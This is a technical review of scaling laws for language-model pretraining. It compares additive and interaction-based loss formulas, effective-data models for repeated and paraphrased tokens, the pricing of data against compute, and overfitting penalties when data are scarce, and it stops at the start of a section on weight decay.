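These differences look small, but loss falls slowly with compute, so a developer can also count them in wasted operations. A twofold error in model size wastes about 16% of the budget, in the sense that a well-divided run could reach the same loss with 16% less compute. A fourfold error wastes about half. For a model m times the best size, the loss above E grows by the factor

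[ β · m^(−α) + α · m^β ] / (α + β)

which doesn't depend on the budget. By this law, a twofold error costs the same fraction of compute in a small experiment as in a very large run.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this budget directly. For 10^21 operations, their analysis gave an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, while the rule from Kaplan and colleagues gave 4.68 billion. They trained models with 2.80 billion and 4.74 billion parameters, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The corrected law predicts a gap of only about 0.009. A developer who followed the older rule at this scale would have had only slightly higher loss, but the two rules diverge as compute grows.

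At a fixed compute budget, halving the model size doubles the number of training tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter rises fourfold. Two laws that recommend 20 and 80 tokens per parameter therefore disagree about model size by only a factor of two. Because the minimum is flat, using either ratio when the other is best wastes only about 16% of the compute.

### Adding an interaction

In the additive law, the benefit of a slightly larger model is

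−∂L/∂N = αA · N^(−α−1)

The term for model size does not include D, the number of training tokens, so a larger model reduces loss by the same amount whether it trains on one billion tokens or one trillion. Model size and data compete only because they share a compute budget.

The usual measure of interaction is the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which describes how the benefit of one resource changes with the amount of the other. It is zero everywhere in the additive law. If it is negative, more data increases the benefit of a larger model. It is positive in the multiplicative law considered earlier, L = K · N^(−α) · D^(−β), because more data leaves less loss for a larger model to remove.

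Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the mixed derivative from Farseer, a public grid of 404 language-model runs with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They fitted a small curved surface to the runs around each point and calculated the derivative from it, without assuming any scaling law. The derivative was nonzero across the grid and mostly negative. The additive law was accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by several percent at the corners, where models had far too much or far too little data for their size.

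Their remedy is to put back an outer power like the one in Kaplan's first formula, while keeping E and letting both inner exponents vary freely:

L(N, D) = E + [ A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) ]^k

They call this the Skaling law. When k = 1 it is the additive law. (Busbridge and colleagues had used the same form in 2025, as part of a law for training small models to imitate larger ones.) Writing u for the sum inside the bracket, the derivatives are:

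∂L/∂N = −k · u^(k−1) · αA · N^(−α−1)

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) · u^(k−2) · αA · N^(−α−1) · βB · D^(−β−1)

Every factor in the second line is positive except k − 1, so the interaction is zero when k = 1 and negative when k is between 0 and 1. On the Farseer grid, the fitted k is 0.41. With the constants from that fit, doubling the size of a 1-billion-parameter model produces a drop in loss about 30% larger at 200 billion training tokens than at 20 billion. Under the additive law, the two drops would be equal.

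Videau and colleagues explain why adding a separate product term, G · N^(−μ) · D^(−ν), fails as a way to model the interaction. For the interaction to be negative, G has to be negative, and the term then rises towards zero as the model grows. Their measurements imply that it would approach zero more slowly than the main term for model size, so for a large model with little data the formula would predict that adding parameters increases the loss. An outer power k avoids this because the loss falls with N and D for every positive k.

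As k approaches zero, with the slope along each axis held fixed, the sum becomes a maximum and only the scarcer resource affects the loss. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form from a model in which common patterns are learned before rare ones. The result holds only up to constant factors, and the sum of two positive numbers always lies between the larger number and twice that number, so the result fits the additive law equally well. Experiments are therefore needed to determine k, although the theory does bear on the exponents.

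Videau and colleagues compared the laws on Farseer and on SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs. The table shows the average percentage error in predicted loss.

| Runs being predicted | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
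| Much larger on both axes | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

One extra constant cuts most errors by a factor of two or three. The exception is the hardest test on Farseer, where the improvement is smaller than the variation between repeated fits. A more elaborate law with nine constants, also called Farseer, did worse than Skaling in all of these tests, although Videau and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to fit. They also propose a plan for fitting their own law to small runs, which uses less compute.

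Skaling helps much less on the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. There the fitted k is 0.77, closer to the additive case, and the error for larger models rises slightly, from 1.16% to 1.28%. The strength of the interaction varies between sets of runs, so a developer can't apply a value of k fitted in one study to another.

### Why the advice changes although k does not move the optimum

For a given budget, the split that minimizes u also minimizes the loss, because raising u to a positive power and adding E doesn't change which split gives the lowest value. The balance αA · N^(−α) = βB · D^(−β) therefore still holds, and so do the formulas for N and D derived from it. Two laws with the same A, B, α and β but different values of k give the same best split.

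In practice the other constants don't stay the same. When researchers fit the additive law to runs that contain an interaction, α, β and E have to absorb curvature that belongs to k. Once k is free, they settle at different values. The direction of the advice depends on the difference between α and β, since the best number of tokens per parameter follows

D / N ∝ C^((α−β) / (α+β))

On Farseer, the additive fit has α = 0.27 and β = 0.24, and the ratio rises slowly with compute, roughly as C^0.03. The Skaling fit has α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, and the ratio falls as C^(−0.11). Videau and colleagues checked the trend without using either law, by smoothing the measured losses and finding where a 1% increase in N lowered the loss as much as a 1% increase in D. Two smoothing methods gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, which is good evidence that the additive fit gets the trend wrong on these runs.

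The two laws differ most in practice far outside the data. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive fit gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling fit and the smoothed data give between 20 and 40. All of these figures are extrapolations, because that budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the main grid. Working back to the top of the grid with the fitted exponents gives around 300 tokens per parameter for the additive fit and somewhere between 50 and 100 for Skaling. These ratios differ at most sixfold, which corresponds to about a 2.4-fold difference in model size, small enough for both laws to describe the runs reasonably well.

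The ratio does not always fall with compute, either. In the Skaling fit to SK-Grid, α is larger than β, so the ratio rises. In the corrected fit to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, α and β are nearly equal, and the ratio falls only from 21.6 at 10^21 operations to about 18 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23.

In Kaplan's first formula, k doesn't affect the optimum, so how fast the best model size grows with compute depends only on the inner exponents, which are 0.8 for N and 1 for D. If D had meant processed tokens, minimizing the formula at fixed compute would have given a model size that grows as C^0.56, not far from the C^0.5 of Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan's much steeper C^0.73 came from the formula in updates, which has no interaction between model size and the number of updates.

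### A more general formula

The additive and Skaling laws both assume that each exponent stays the same over the whole range. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, drop that assumption and allow for other variables, such as the learning rate. Their formula has several layers, built from a power law that can bend. For N and D with one bend, the basic block is:

K(N, D) = b · N^(−c) · D^(−g) · [ 1 + (N^p · D^q / d)^(1/|f|) ]^(−f)

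All the letters except N and D are fitted constants. The slope changes around the values where N^p · D^q = d, so the model size at which the curve bends can depend on the amount of data. The constant f sets how sharp the bend is. Each additional bend adds another bracket to the formula. With no bends, the block is the multiplicative law.

The next layer adds a block for both resources together to a block for each one alone:

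R = K(N, D) + K(N) + K(D)

The single-resource blocks describe the loss that remains when only that resource is scarce. A third layer limits how bad the loss can get, for example to the level of random guessing, and adds terms for settings that do harm when they are too high:

Q = 1 / (1/R + 1/a) + Σ 1 / (R_s + 1/a_s)

Each R_s has the same form as R but its own constants. The full law uses two copies of Q:

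L = E + 1 / [ 1 / (Q₁ + 1 / (Q₂ + 1/a₁)) + 1/a₂ ]

The part with Q₂ represents overfitting and matters when a model makes more than one pass over its data. The constant a₂ is an upper limit for measures such as error rate and drops out for ordinary loss. For one pass with well-chosen settings, the law reduces to L = E + 1 / (1/R + 1/a). If the loss is also far below the level of random guessing, the law reduces further to L = E + R.

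The simpler laws are special cases of E + R. Removing the joint block and all the bends gives the additive law. Keeping only the joint block, with g = 0, f = −k, c = p = αk and q = −βk, gives Skaling. The joint block is therefore where model size and data can interact.

Caballero and colleagues fitted their law and several rivals to smaller runs, then predicted larger ones. On the loss data of Hoffmann and colleagues, switching from the additive law to theirs cut the typical error from about 1.7% to 0.4%. On runs with a constant learning rate, the error fell from about 7.2% to 0.8% for a standard transformer and from 3.1% to 0.5% for a recurrent model. Overall, their law gave the best predictions on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image-classification tasks. On three-variable data that included repeated tokens, its error was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for an earlier law for repeated data.

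A simpler formula achieves much of this gain. On the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, a version with only E + R had an error of 0.44%, compared with 0.38% for the complete law, and the uncertainties overlap. The gain doesn't fit easily with the results of Videau and colleagues, who found almost no improvement from adding k to the additive law for the same experiments. They used the reconstructed data and a different error measure, so the two comparisons aren't exactly equivalent. The extra bends and separate blocks may also capture something that a single exponent can't.

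Better predictions matter most when a developer wants to know what loss a large run will reach. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the additive law describes Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for held-out runs get worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widens.

The general formula is less convenient for choosing a split because it gives no direct expression for the best N and D. A planner has to search along 6ND = C for the point where N · ∂L/∂N = D · ∂L/∂D, the same balance as before, while also setting the other variables, such as the learning rate, to their best values.

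## How much is a repeated or rewritten token worth when data are scarce?

Repeated tokens count the same as fresh ones in the additive law, so when data are scarce, researchers replace D with effective data, the amount of fresh data that would lower the loss as much in a single pass as the repeated data did.

### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that each pass over a dataset is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. Successive passes over U unique tokens are then worth U, (1 − δ)U, (1 − δ)²U and so on, and their total can never exceed U/δ. They replaced this sum with a smooth approximation:

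D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is the number of passes after the first, and repeats can add at most R* · U effective tokens. A fit to 182 runs on web text, with models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters, gave R* = 15.4, so each pass adds about 6% fewer effective tokens than the one before.

The full law also discounts parameters. They count in full up to the compute-optimal size for one pass over the unique data (0.051 × U, or about 20 tokens per parameter). Beyond that size their value declines by the same kind of exponential, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4:

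L = 1.87 + 521 · N_eff^(−0.353) + 1488 · D_eff^(−0.353)

Suppose a developer has 10 billion unique tokens. The table shows the formula's value for the data term and the value it would have if every token were fresh.

| Epochs | Training tokens | Effective data | Average worth of a repeated token | Loss from limited data | Same, all tokens fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | – | 0.443 | 0.443 |
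| 2 | 20 billion | 19.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.349 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37.3 billion | 0.91 | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 8 | 80 billion | 66.2 billion | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.213 |
| 16 | 160 billion | 106 billion | 0.64 | 0.193 | 0.166 |
| 40 | 400 billion | 152 billion | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 1 trillion | 164 billion | 0.16 | 0.165 | 0.087 |

The common rule that data can be repeated for up to four epochs comes from this study. In its largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

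The rule describes how long repeated data stays nearly as good as fresh data, not when to stop training. In the table, going from four passes to 16 still lowers the loss by 0.086, so a developer with spare compute and no way to get more text should train well past four passes. Going from 40 passes to 100 lowers the loss by less than 0.005.

The formula cannot describe a loss that rises with more passes over the data, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs where they saw this happen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for this overfitting.

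### A ceiling that varies with the corpus

A single R* for every model and dataset is a strong assumption. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it vary in what they call the Compute-Data law. The law covers any derived tokens, meaning tokens that a developer makes from existing data by repeating or paraphrasing it:

L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (U + η · r · U)^(−β)

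η = (R* / r) · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

R* = K · (U/N)^ρ · N^σ

The ratio r is now the number of derived tokens per original token, which for repetition is still the number of extra passes. The effectiveness η is the average value of a derived token relative to a fresh token, from 1 (equal value) down to 0 (no value). If R* is constant, the data term is the same as Muennighoff's.

Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, with up to 120 billion derived tokens. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and limits memorization. Runs with more repetition needed much more weight decay. To produce paraphrases, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times as questions, FAQs, tables or mathematics problems.

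The fitted constants were:

| Derived tokens | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10.93 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Paraphrase | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 |

A constant ceiling fitted the repetition runs worse, with a typical error in log loss of 0.028 instead of 0.020.

Qin and colleagues conclude that derived data become less effective as models grow. This is true at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, where a larger model also has a larger corpus. With the corpus held fixed, multiplying out the formula for repetition gives

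R* = K · U^(−0.42) · N^(0.01)

and model size almost disappears. By these estimates, whose confidence intervals are wide, the ceiling on repetition depends almost entirely on how much unique text the developer has. For 10 billion tokens it is about 4.3 with a 500-million-parameter model and 4.4 with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. That corpus can therefore never be worth more than about 53 billion fresh tokens, compared with 164 billion under the older law.

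The new law may overestimate the harm of repeating large corpora. For the 8.7-billion-parameter run above, it predicts that four passes over 44 billion tokens would raise the loss by about 2%. The measured increase was 0.5%, and Muennighoff's full law predicts 0.7%. The two studies used different text, and the run is far larger than any that Qin and colleagues used to fit their law.

### Which resource is limiting the run?

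The Compute-Data law has three limiting cases, which a planner can use to decide what to buy next:

- One pass over the data, with no derived tokens: E + A · N^(−α) + B · U^(−β)
- Unlimited derived tokens from the same data: E + A · N^(−α) + B · [U(1 + R*)]^(−β)
- Unlimited fresh data: E + A · N^(−α)

A run whose loss lies between the first two values is compute-bound, since more passes or paraphrases would still help. Between the second and third it is data-bound, and only fresh text will lower the loss much. At the third value it is model-bound and needs more parameters. No real run quite reaches the third value, so the planner has to decide how close a run must be to count as model-bound.

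For a 500-million-parameter model with 10 billion unique tokens, the published constants give a loss of 2.80 after one pass, 2.42 with unlimited repetition, and 2.06 with unlimited fresh data. The law predicts a loss of 2.51 after four passes, so four passes achieve about three-quarters of the possible gain from repetition. After eleven passes the predicted loss is 2.43 and the run is effectively data-bound, because more compute could lower the loss by only 0.01, while unlimited fresh data could lower it by 0.37.

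A small pilot can mislead a planner about the value of repetition. If the pilot uses a hundredth of the data and a model a hundredth of the size, its ceiling R* is six to seven times higher than the full run's, so extra passes keep helping for much longer. The planner has to fit the law to several sizes and extrapolate. When Qin and colleagues fitted it to their 14- and 30-million-parameter models, its predictions for larger ones were off by about 8%, which is a large error when the whole gap between one pass and unlimited repetition in the example is only 14%. Including 60-million-parameter models in the fit cut the error to about 5%.

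Their recommended number of passes also needs care, because it uses a different stopping criterion from the four-epoch rule. They recommend stopping once repeats have delivered 90% of their maximum benefit, after about 2.3 × R* extra passes. By then, the latest repeated token is worth a tenth of a fresh one, whereas the four-epoch rule stops while repeated tokens are still worth nine-tenths of a fresh one on average. They report that the two recommendations match only for models of around 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter. Under Muennighoff's constants, the 90% criterion would allow about 36 epochs.

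### When repeats lose their value

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided inferring the value of repeats from a fitted law. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they measured the loss after one pass over various amounts of fresh data. They then looked up how much fresh data would have matched each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeat fell to half the value of fresh data after about

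2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes repeats. That is four to five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

Repeats therefore hold their value longer when there are more unique tokens per parameter, the opposite of what the Compute-Data law implies. For a 100-million-parameter model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, the average repeat loses half its value after about 10 epochs by Chai and Xiong's formula and 14 by the Compute-Data law. With only two unique tokens per parameter, this takes about 5 epochs by Chai and Xiong's formula and 36 by the Compute-Data law.

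Chai and Xiong point out that the loss curve is often so flat that a tiny fitting error greatly changes the inferred effective data. No law with η between 0 and 1 can describe a run that ends worse than a single pass, as about a quarter of their comparable repeated runs did. The training recipe is another likely cause. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, whereas Qin and colleagues raised it as repetition increased, and a model with little data per parameter is most prone to memorizing. So a developer who plans many passes should set aside compute for tuning weight decay, and should distrust a count of safe epochs from a study that used a different setting.

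Chai and Xiong found that repeating each block of data several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole corpus, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. After 16 epochs on computer code, the loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, but on books it had not risen. Sources with more predictable tokens could generally be repeated fewer times before the loss rose. Smooth, regular time series might behave more like code than like books, though these experiments covered only text.

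### When paraphrasing beats repetition

In the Compute-Data law, the better strategy for a developer with ample compute is the one with the higher ceiling. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give:

| Parameters | Unique tokens | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 13.6 | 35 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.7 |
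| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 60 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 |

Paraphrasing is clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition is clearly better above about 190 million. Between those sizes, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. The value of 35 is an extrapolation, because no document had more than 16 paraphrases. With less data per parameter, repetition overtakes paraphrasing at a larger model size. Qin and colleagues recommend paraphrasing for models of up to about 600 million parameters with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, and expect it to be ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more.

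These comparisons leave out the compute spent on writing the paraphrases, because a developer can produce them separately from training. The omission matters most where paraphrasing looks best. By the 2N rule, a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses about 3.4 billion operations to write each token, not counting those needed to read the source. Training a 100-million-parameter model takes only 0.6 billion operations per token. With the compute needed to write and train on one paraphrased token, the developer could train on nearly seven repeated ones. For a 600-million-parameter model, writing a token and training on it take about the same compute. Several models can share one set of paraphrases, which spreads the writing compute across them.

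*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts the compute used to generate its synthetic data. Generation and the longer pretraining together took 5.0 times as much compute as simple repetition for a 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as much for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At the smaller size, generation alone took 27% of the total, which was more than the entire repetition run used.

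Newer experiments also cast doubt on the prediction that rewriting stops helping as models grow. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model limited to 5 billion tokens of natural text. Repeating that text increased the loss after three epochs. Training on rewrites of it produced a model that outperformed the one that wrote the rewrites. For the same sizes, however, the Compute-Data law predicts a higher ceiling for repetition (5.9) than for rewriting (3.9).

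*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds the opposite effect of size. When the goal was to learn facts from particular documents, paraphrases helped models with 7 billion parameters or more and slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. They helped mainly by preventing the collapse that followed about 20 exposures to the same text, and large batches also prevented much of it. Both results can hold, because learning specific facts is a different goal from lowering average loss. But the quality of the paraphraser, the batch size and the goal all seem to affect when paraphrasing helps, and the Compute-Data law holds all three constant.

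### Pricing data against compute

So far U has been fixed. Often a developer can buy more data, for example by licensing text, paying experts or running simulations. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, put the price of data into the allocation. In the notation used here, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h)

h = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β) + c · N^γ · U^(−δ)

L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The first two terms of h account for limited model size and limited training. The third is an overfitting penalty that grows with model size and shrinks as unique data increases.

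If a unique token costs p_U and one operation costs p_C, the total cost is p_U · U + 6 · p_C · N · D. At the best allocation, the last dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether we spend it on parameters, unique data or further training. There is only one such allocation, and a standard optimizer can find it.

Bryant and Liu illustrate this with a budget worth about 10^22 operations. The price ratio is the number of operations that cost as much as one unique token. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a ratio of 10^12 means that unique tokens cost a dollar per million.

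| Price ratio | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free data) | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10^10 (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
| 10^12 (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| 10^13 (expert or simulated data) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

When data are expensive, it is better to train a smaller model for more passes over a smaller corpus. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for the example. The epoch counts are especially doubtful, because a repeated token lowers this law's training term as much as a fresh one would. Under Muennighoff's formula, 80 passes over 6.3 billion tokens would be worth only about 103 billion fresh tokens, a fifth of the number processed.

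Data the developer already owns are free. If the best U is larger than the existing stock, the calculation is the same as before, with the value of that stock added to the budget. Otherwise the developer should use all the data it owns and spend the budget on compute.

The law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with more compute or more data. One of the two exceptions was a set of small language models trained for many epochs, where its error in log loss was 0.183 on the runs that used the most compute, compared with 0.079 for Muennighoff's law. Because that exception involves repeated text, which is the concern here, a developer should fit both laws before relying on either.

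### When only one source is scarce

A developer may have plenty of English web text but little German or mathematical text, and may train on a mixture of the plentiful and scarce sources. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied such mixtures in over 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. If the scarce source contains U unique tokens and makes up a share w of the D training tokens, the model passes over it w · D / U times. With a corpus of 100 million German tokens and a run of 10 billion tokens, a 15% share means 15 passes.

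Sedova and colleagues found that loss on German text was lowest when the models saw the scarce data up to 15 or 20 times. The best number of repetitions rose with longer training and fell with model size. They contrast this with the four-epoch rule, but their figure marks where repetition stops helping. It is closer to the point, at about 16 epochs, where Muennighoff and colleagues saw returns fade. Fresh English text still appears to delay overfitting.

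Their law applies the effective-data formula only to the scarce source:

D_eff = (1 − w) · D + τ · U · [1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(p−1)/r₁))]

L = E + C · N^(−β) + B · N^δ · D_eff^(−α) + γ · w

Here p is the number of passes, r₁ corresponds to R*, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one for predicting the scarce kind of text. Generic tokens never lose value. Because of the factor N^δ, a data shortage hurts larger models more, so increasing model size helps more when there are more data. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction in the same direction.

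The law is more useful for avoiding bad mixtures than for finding the best one. Sedova and colleagues tested a version fitted separately to each model size by comparing the mixtures it recommended with the best mixtures in their experiments. Following its recommendations wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, and at least 76% in a tenth of cases. The median was 88% for a law that treats repeated tokens as new.

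Repetition is riskier when the repeated text has no special value. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training tokens and varied how often each document appeared. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition would have done with two-thirds of the compute.

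Developers can sometimes also choose how scarce their data are by changing how strictly they filter. Sedova and colleagues filtered web text by quality and compared the top 1% of documents, about 26 million tokens, with broader selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, a narrower band between the 95th and 99th percentiles did better. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget, and a developer who plans a longer run should accept somewhat lower-quality text to avoid excessive repetition.

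## With data fixed, should extra compute buy a larger model or more passes?

A developer who has already used all the available text once can spend more compute on a larger model or on more passes. The compute budget is C = 6 × N × U × (1 + r), where r is the number of passes after the first. With C and U fixed, doubling the model size N halves the total number of passes.

Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing the number of passes faster than the size of the model, because their formula discounts excess parameters about three times as fast as repeated tokens. In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, advising a larger model trained for fewer passes above a certain budget.

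### An explicit penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the additive law to the single-pass runs and froze its constants. Then they compared the loss of each repeated run with the loss that this law would give if every repeated token were fresh. The gap grew with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrank as unique data increased. Their simplest law adds one term to describe it:

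L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · [U(1 + r)]^(−β) + P · r · N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens in full, so further passes still help the model learn. The last term is the loss added by overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, and each further pass increases it by an equal amount, proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. The fitted P is 0.023, so for a model with one parameter per unique token, this term grows by 0.023 with each extra pass. Chai and Xiong found almost the same relation in their own runs, where the excess loss grew as r · N/U raised to the power 1.07.

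The two-parameter version of the penalty is P · r · (N/U)^κ. The fitted κ is 1.05, so it differs little from the simplest one. The four-parameter version is

P · r^δ · (N / U^γ)^κ

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Because δ is above 1, each pass does more damage than the one before. The constant γ lets model size and unique data have effects of different strength. Doubling the extra passes multiplies this penalty by 3.2, doubling the model multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the unique data cuts it by 45%. On repeated runs, the one-parameter law accounts for 95% of the variation in loss and the four-parameter law for 99%. Muennighoff's formula, refitted to the same runs, accounts for 58%.

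### Why the recommended path turns back

Suppose a developer keeps the number of passes fixed and spends ten times the compute on a larger model. Under the four-parameter law, the loss from limited model size halves, but the penalty for repeating data grows 22-fold. Adding passes also increases the penalty. With a single pass (r = 0), the penalty is zero at any model size. As compute grows, the number of passes that gives the lowest predicted loss therefore falls back towards one.

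With 500 million unique tokens, the published constants give about five passes as the best choice at 6 × 10^18 operations, but only three at 2 × 10^19. The predicted loss is lowest at about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, with a model of roughly 900 million parameters and just over four passes. Beyond that budget, even the best split gives a higher predicted loss. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a pathology of the recipe and finds that, with 100 million unique tokens, the loss starts to rise between 10^18 and 10^19 operations.

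Perplexity also fell and then rose in the models that Lovelace and colleagues trained along this path. With 500 million tokens, it went from 18.48 at 10^19 operations to 17.73 at 2 × 10^19, then to 18.16 at 3 × 10^19. A developer doesn't have to spend the whole budget, so past the minimum it is better to stop adding compute or change the training recipe than to follow the path further.

The far end of the path is also doubtful because the law assumes that a single pass carries no penalty, however large the model. But in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models for one pass on 100 million tokens and found that the loss rose from 4.87 with 72 million parameters to 5.30 with 1.4 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that models above 2 billion parameters did worse than smaller ones after one pass over that much text.

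### A direct test of three laws

Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration with the lowest predicted loss under each of three laws: the plain additive law, which treats repeated tokens as new, Muennighoff's formula, and their own four-parameter law. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The middle columns break down the loss predicted by the four-parameter law for each run.

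| Law that chose the run | Parameters | Passes | Loss from limited model size | Loss from limited training | Overfitting penalty | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 21.1 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.7 | 19.34 |
| Four-parameter | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 18.5 | 17.73 |

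Going from three passes to ten lowers the part of the loss due to limited training by 0.24, but the penalty cancels almost all of that reduction. The smaller model also adds 0.14 to the loss.

The order was the same in two tests with less compute, although in one of them the perplexities were much closer (18.95, 18.65 and 18.48). When the group repeated two of the winning runs, perplexity changed by at most 0.04, so even these small differences are probably real. Choices based on the four-parameter law also did best on average across 19 language tasks.

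This is good evidence that the penalty describes these runs better than Muennighoff's formula does. It doesn't test the advice that Muennighoff and colleagues published, because the second row uses their formula with constants refitted to the new runs. The refitted formula favours a larger model than the additive law does, whereas the published version favours a smaller one.

### Why the two groups disagreed

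Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the baseline law. Muennighoff and colleagues took their additive law from 54 runs by Hoffmann and colleagues on the same corpus, and used their own runs only to estimate how fast repeated tokens and excess parameters lose value. The borrowed law explains 71% of the variation in their 29 single-pass runs, and refitting it to those runs raises this to 99%. With the refitted law, the constant for excess parameters rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that they lose almost no value, and the formula then favors larger models instead of more passes.

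That explains the formula convincingly, since a sound baseline should at least fit the runs without repetition. But Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their formula directly, by training the model it predicted to be best for 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. This model had 27% fewer parameters than the one predicted by the additive law, and it reached a lower loss.

The borrowed baseline also set the size of the losing model, about 8.7 billion parameters. Under the additive law that Lovelace and colleagues refitted to these experiments, the best size for this budget would be about 5.5 billion even if all the data were fresh. The winning model, at roughly 6.3 billion, was closer to that size and may have won because its rival was too large even for fresh data. The measured losses stand, but they are weak evidence that repetition favours smaller models.

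The refit supports using a larger model more clearly than it supports any particular size, because the best size depends heavily on which runs the law is fitted to. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the four-parameter law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes when fitted to Lovelace and colleagues' runs, but about 240 million parameters and 28 passes when fitted to Muennighoff's. The penalty favours a larger model in both cases, but with Muennighoff's runs it raises the best size only from about 210 million to 240 million parameters.

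Much of the difference comes from how well the models learned on the first pass. After one pass over 500 million tokens, the loss from limited training is 2.31 with Muennighoff's constants and 0.95 with the other set, so further passes can lower the loss much more in Muennighoff's set-up. A developer should therefore fit the additive law to single-pass runs with their own recipe before deciding how often to repeat the data.

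Chai and Xiong take a third position, that the model and the number of passes should grow together. Their best predicted runs stay at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, so both grow roughly as the square root of compute until the loss stops improving. With 500 million unique tokens, the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. The constants from Lovelace and colleagues imply that the loss reaches its minimum after a similar number of passes, but with a model more than five times as large.

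Chai and Xiong also measured how the best number of passes over a fixed corpus changes with model size. It fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This supports the idea that larger models overfit sooner, but it doesn't show which size to choose.

### How weight decay changes the answer

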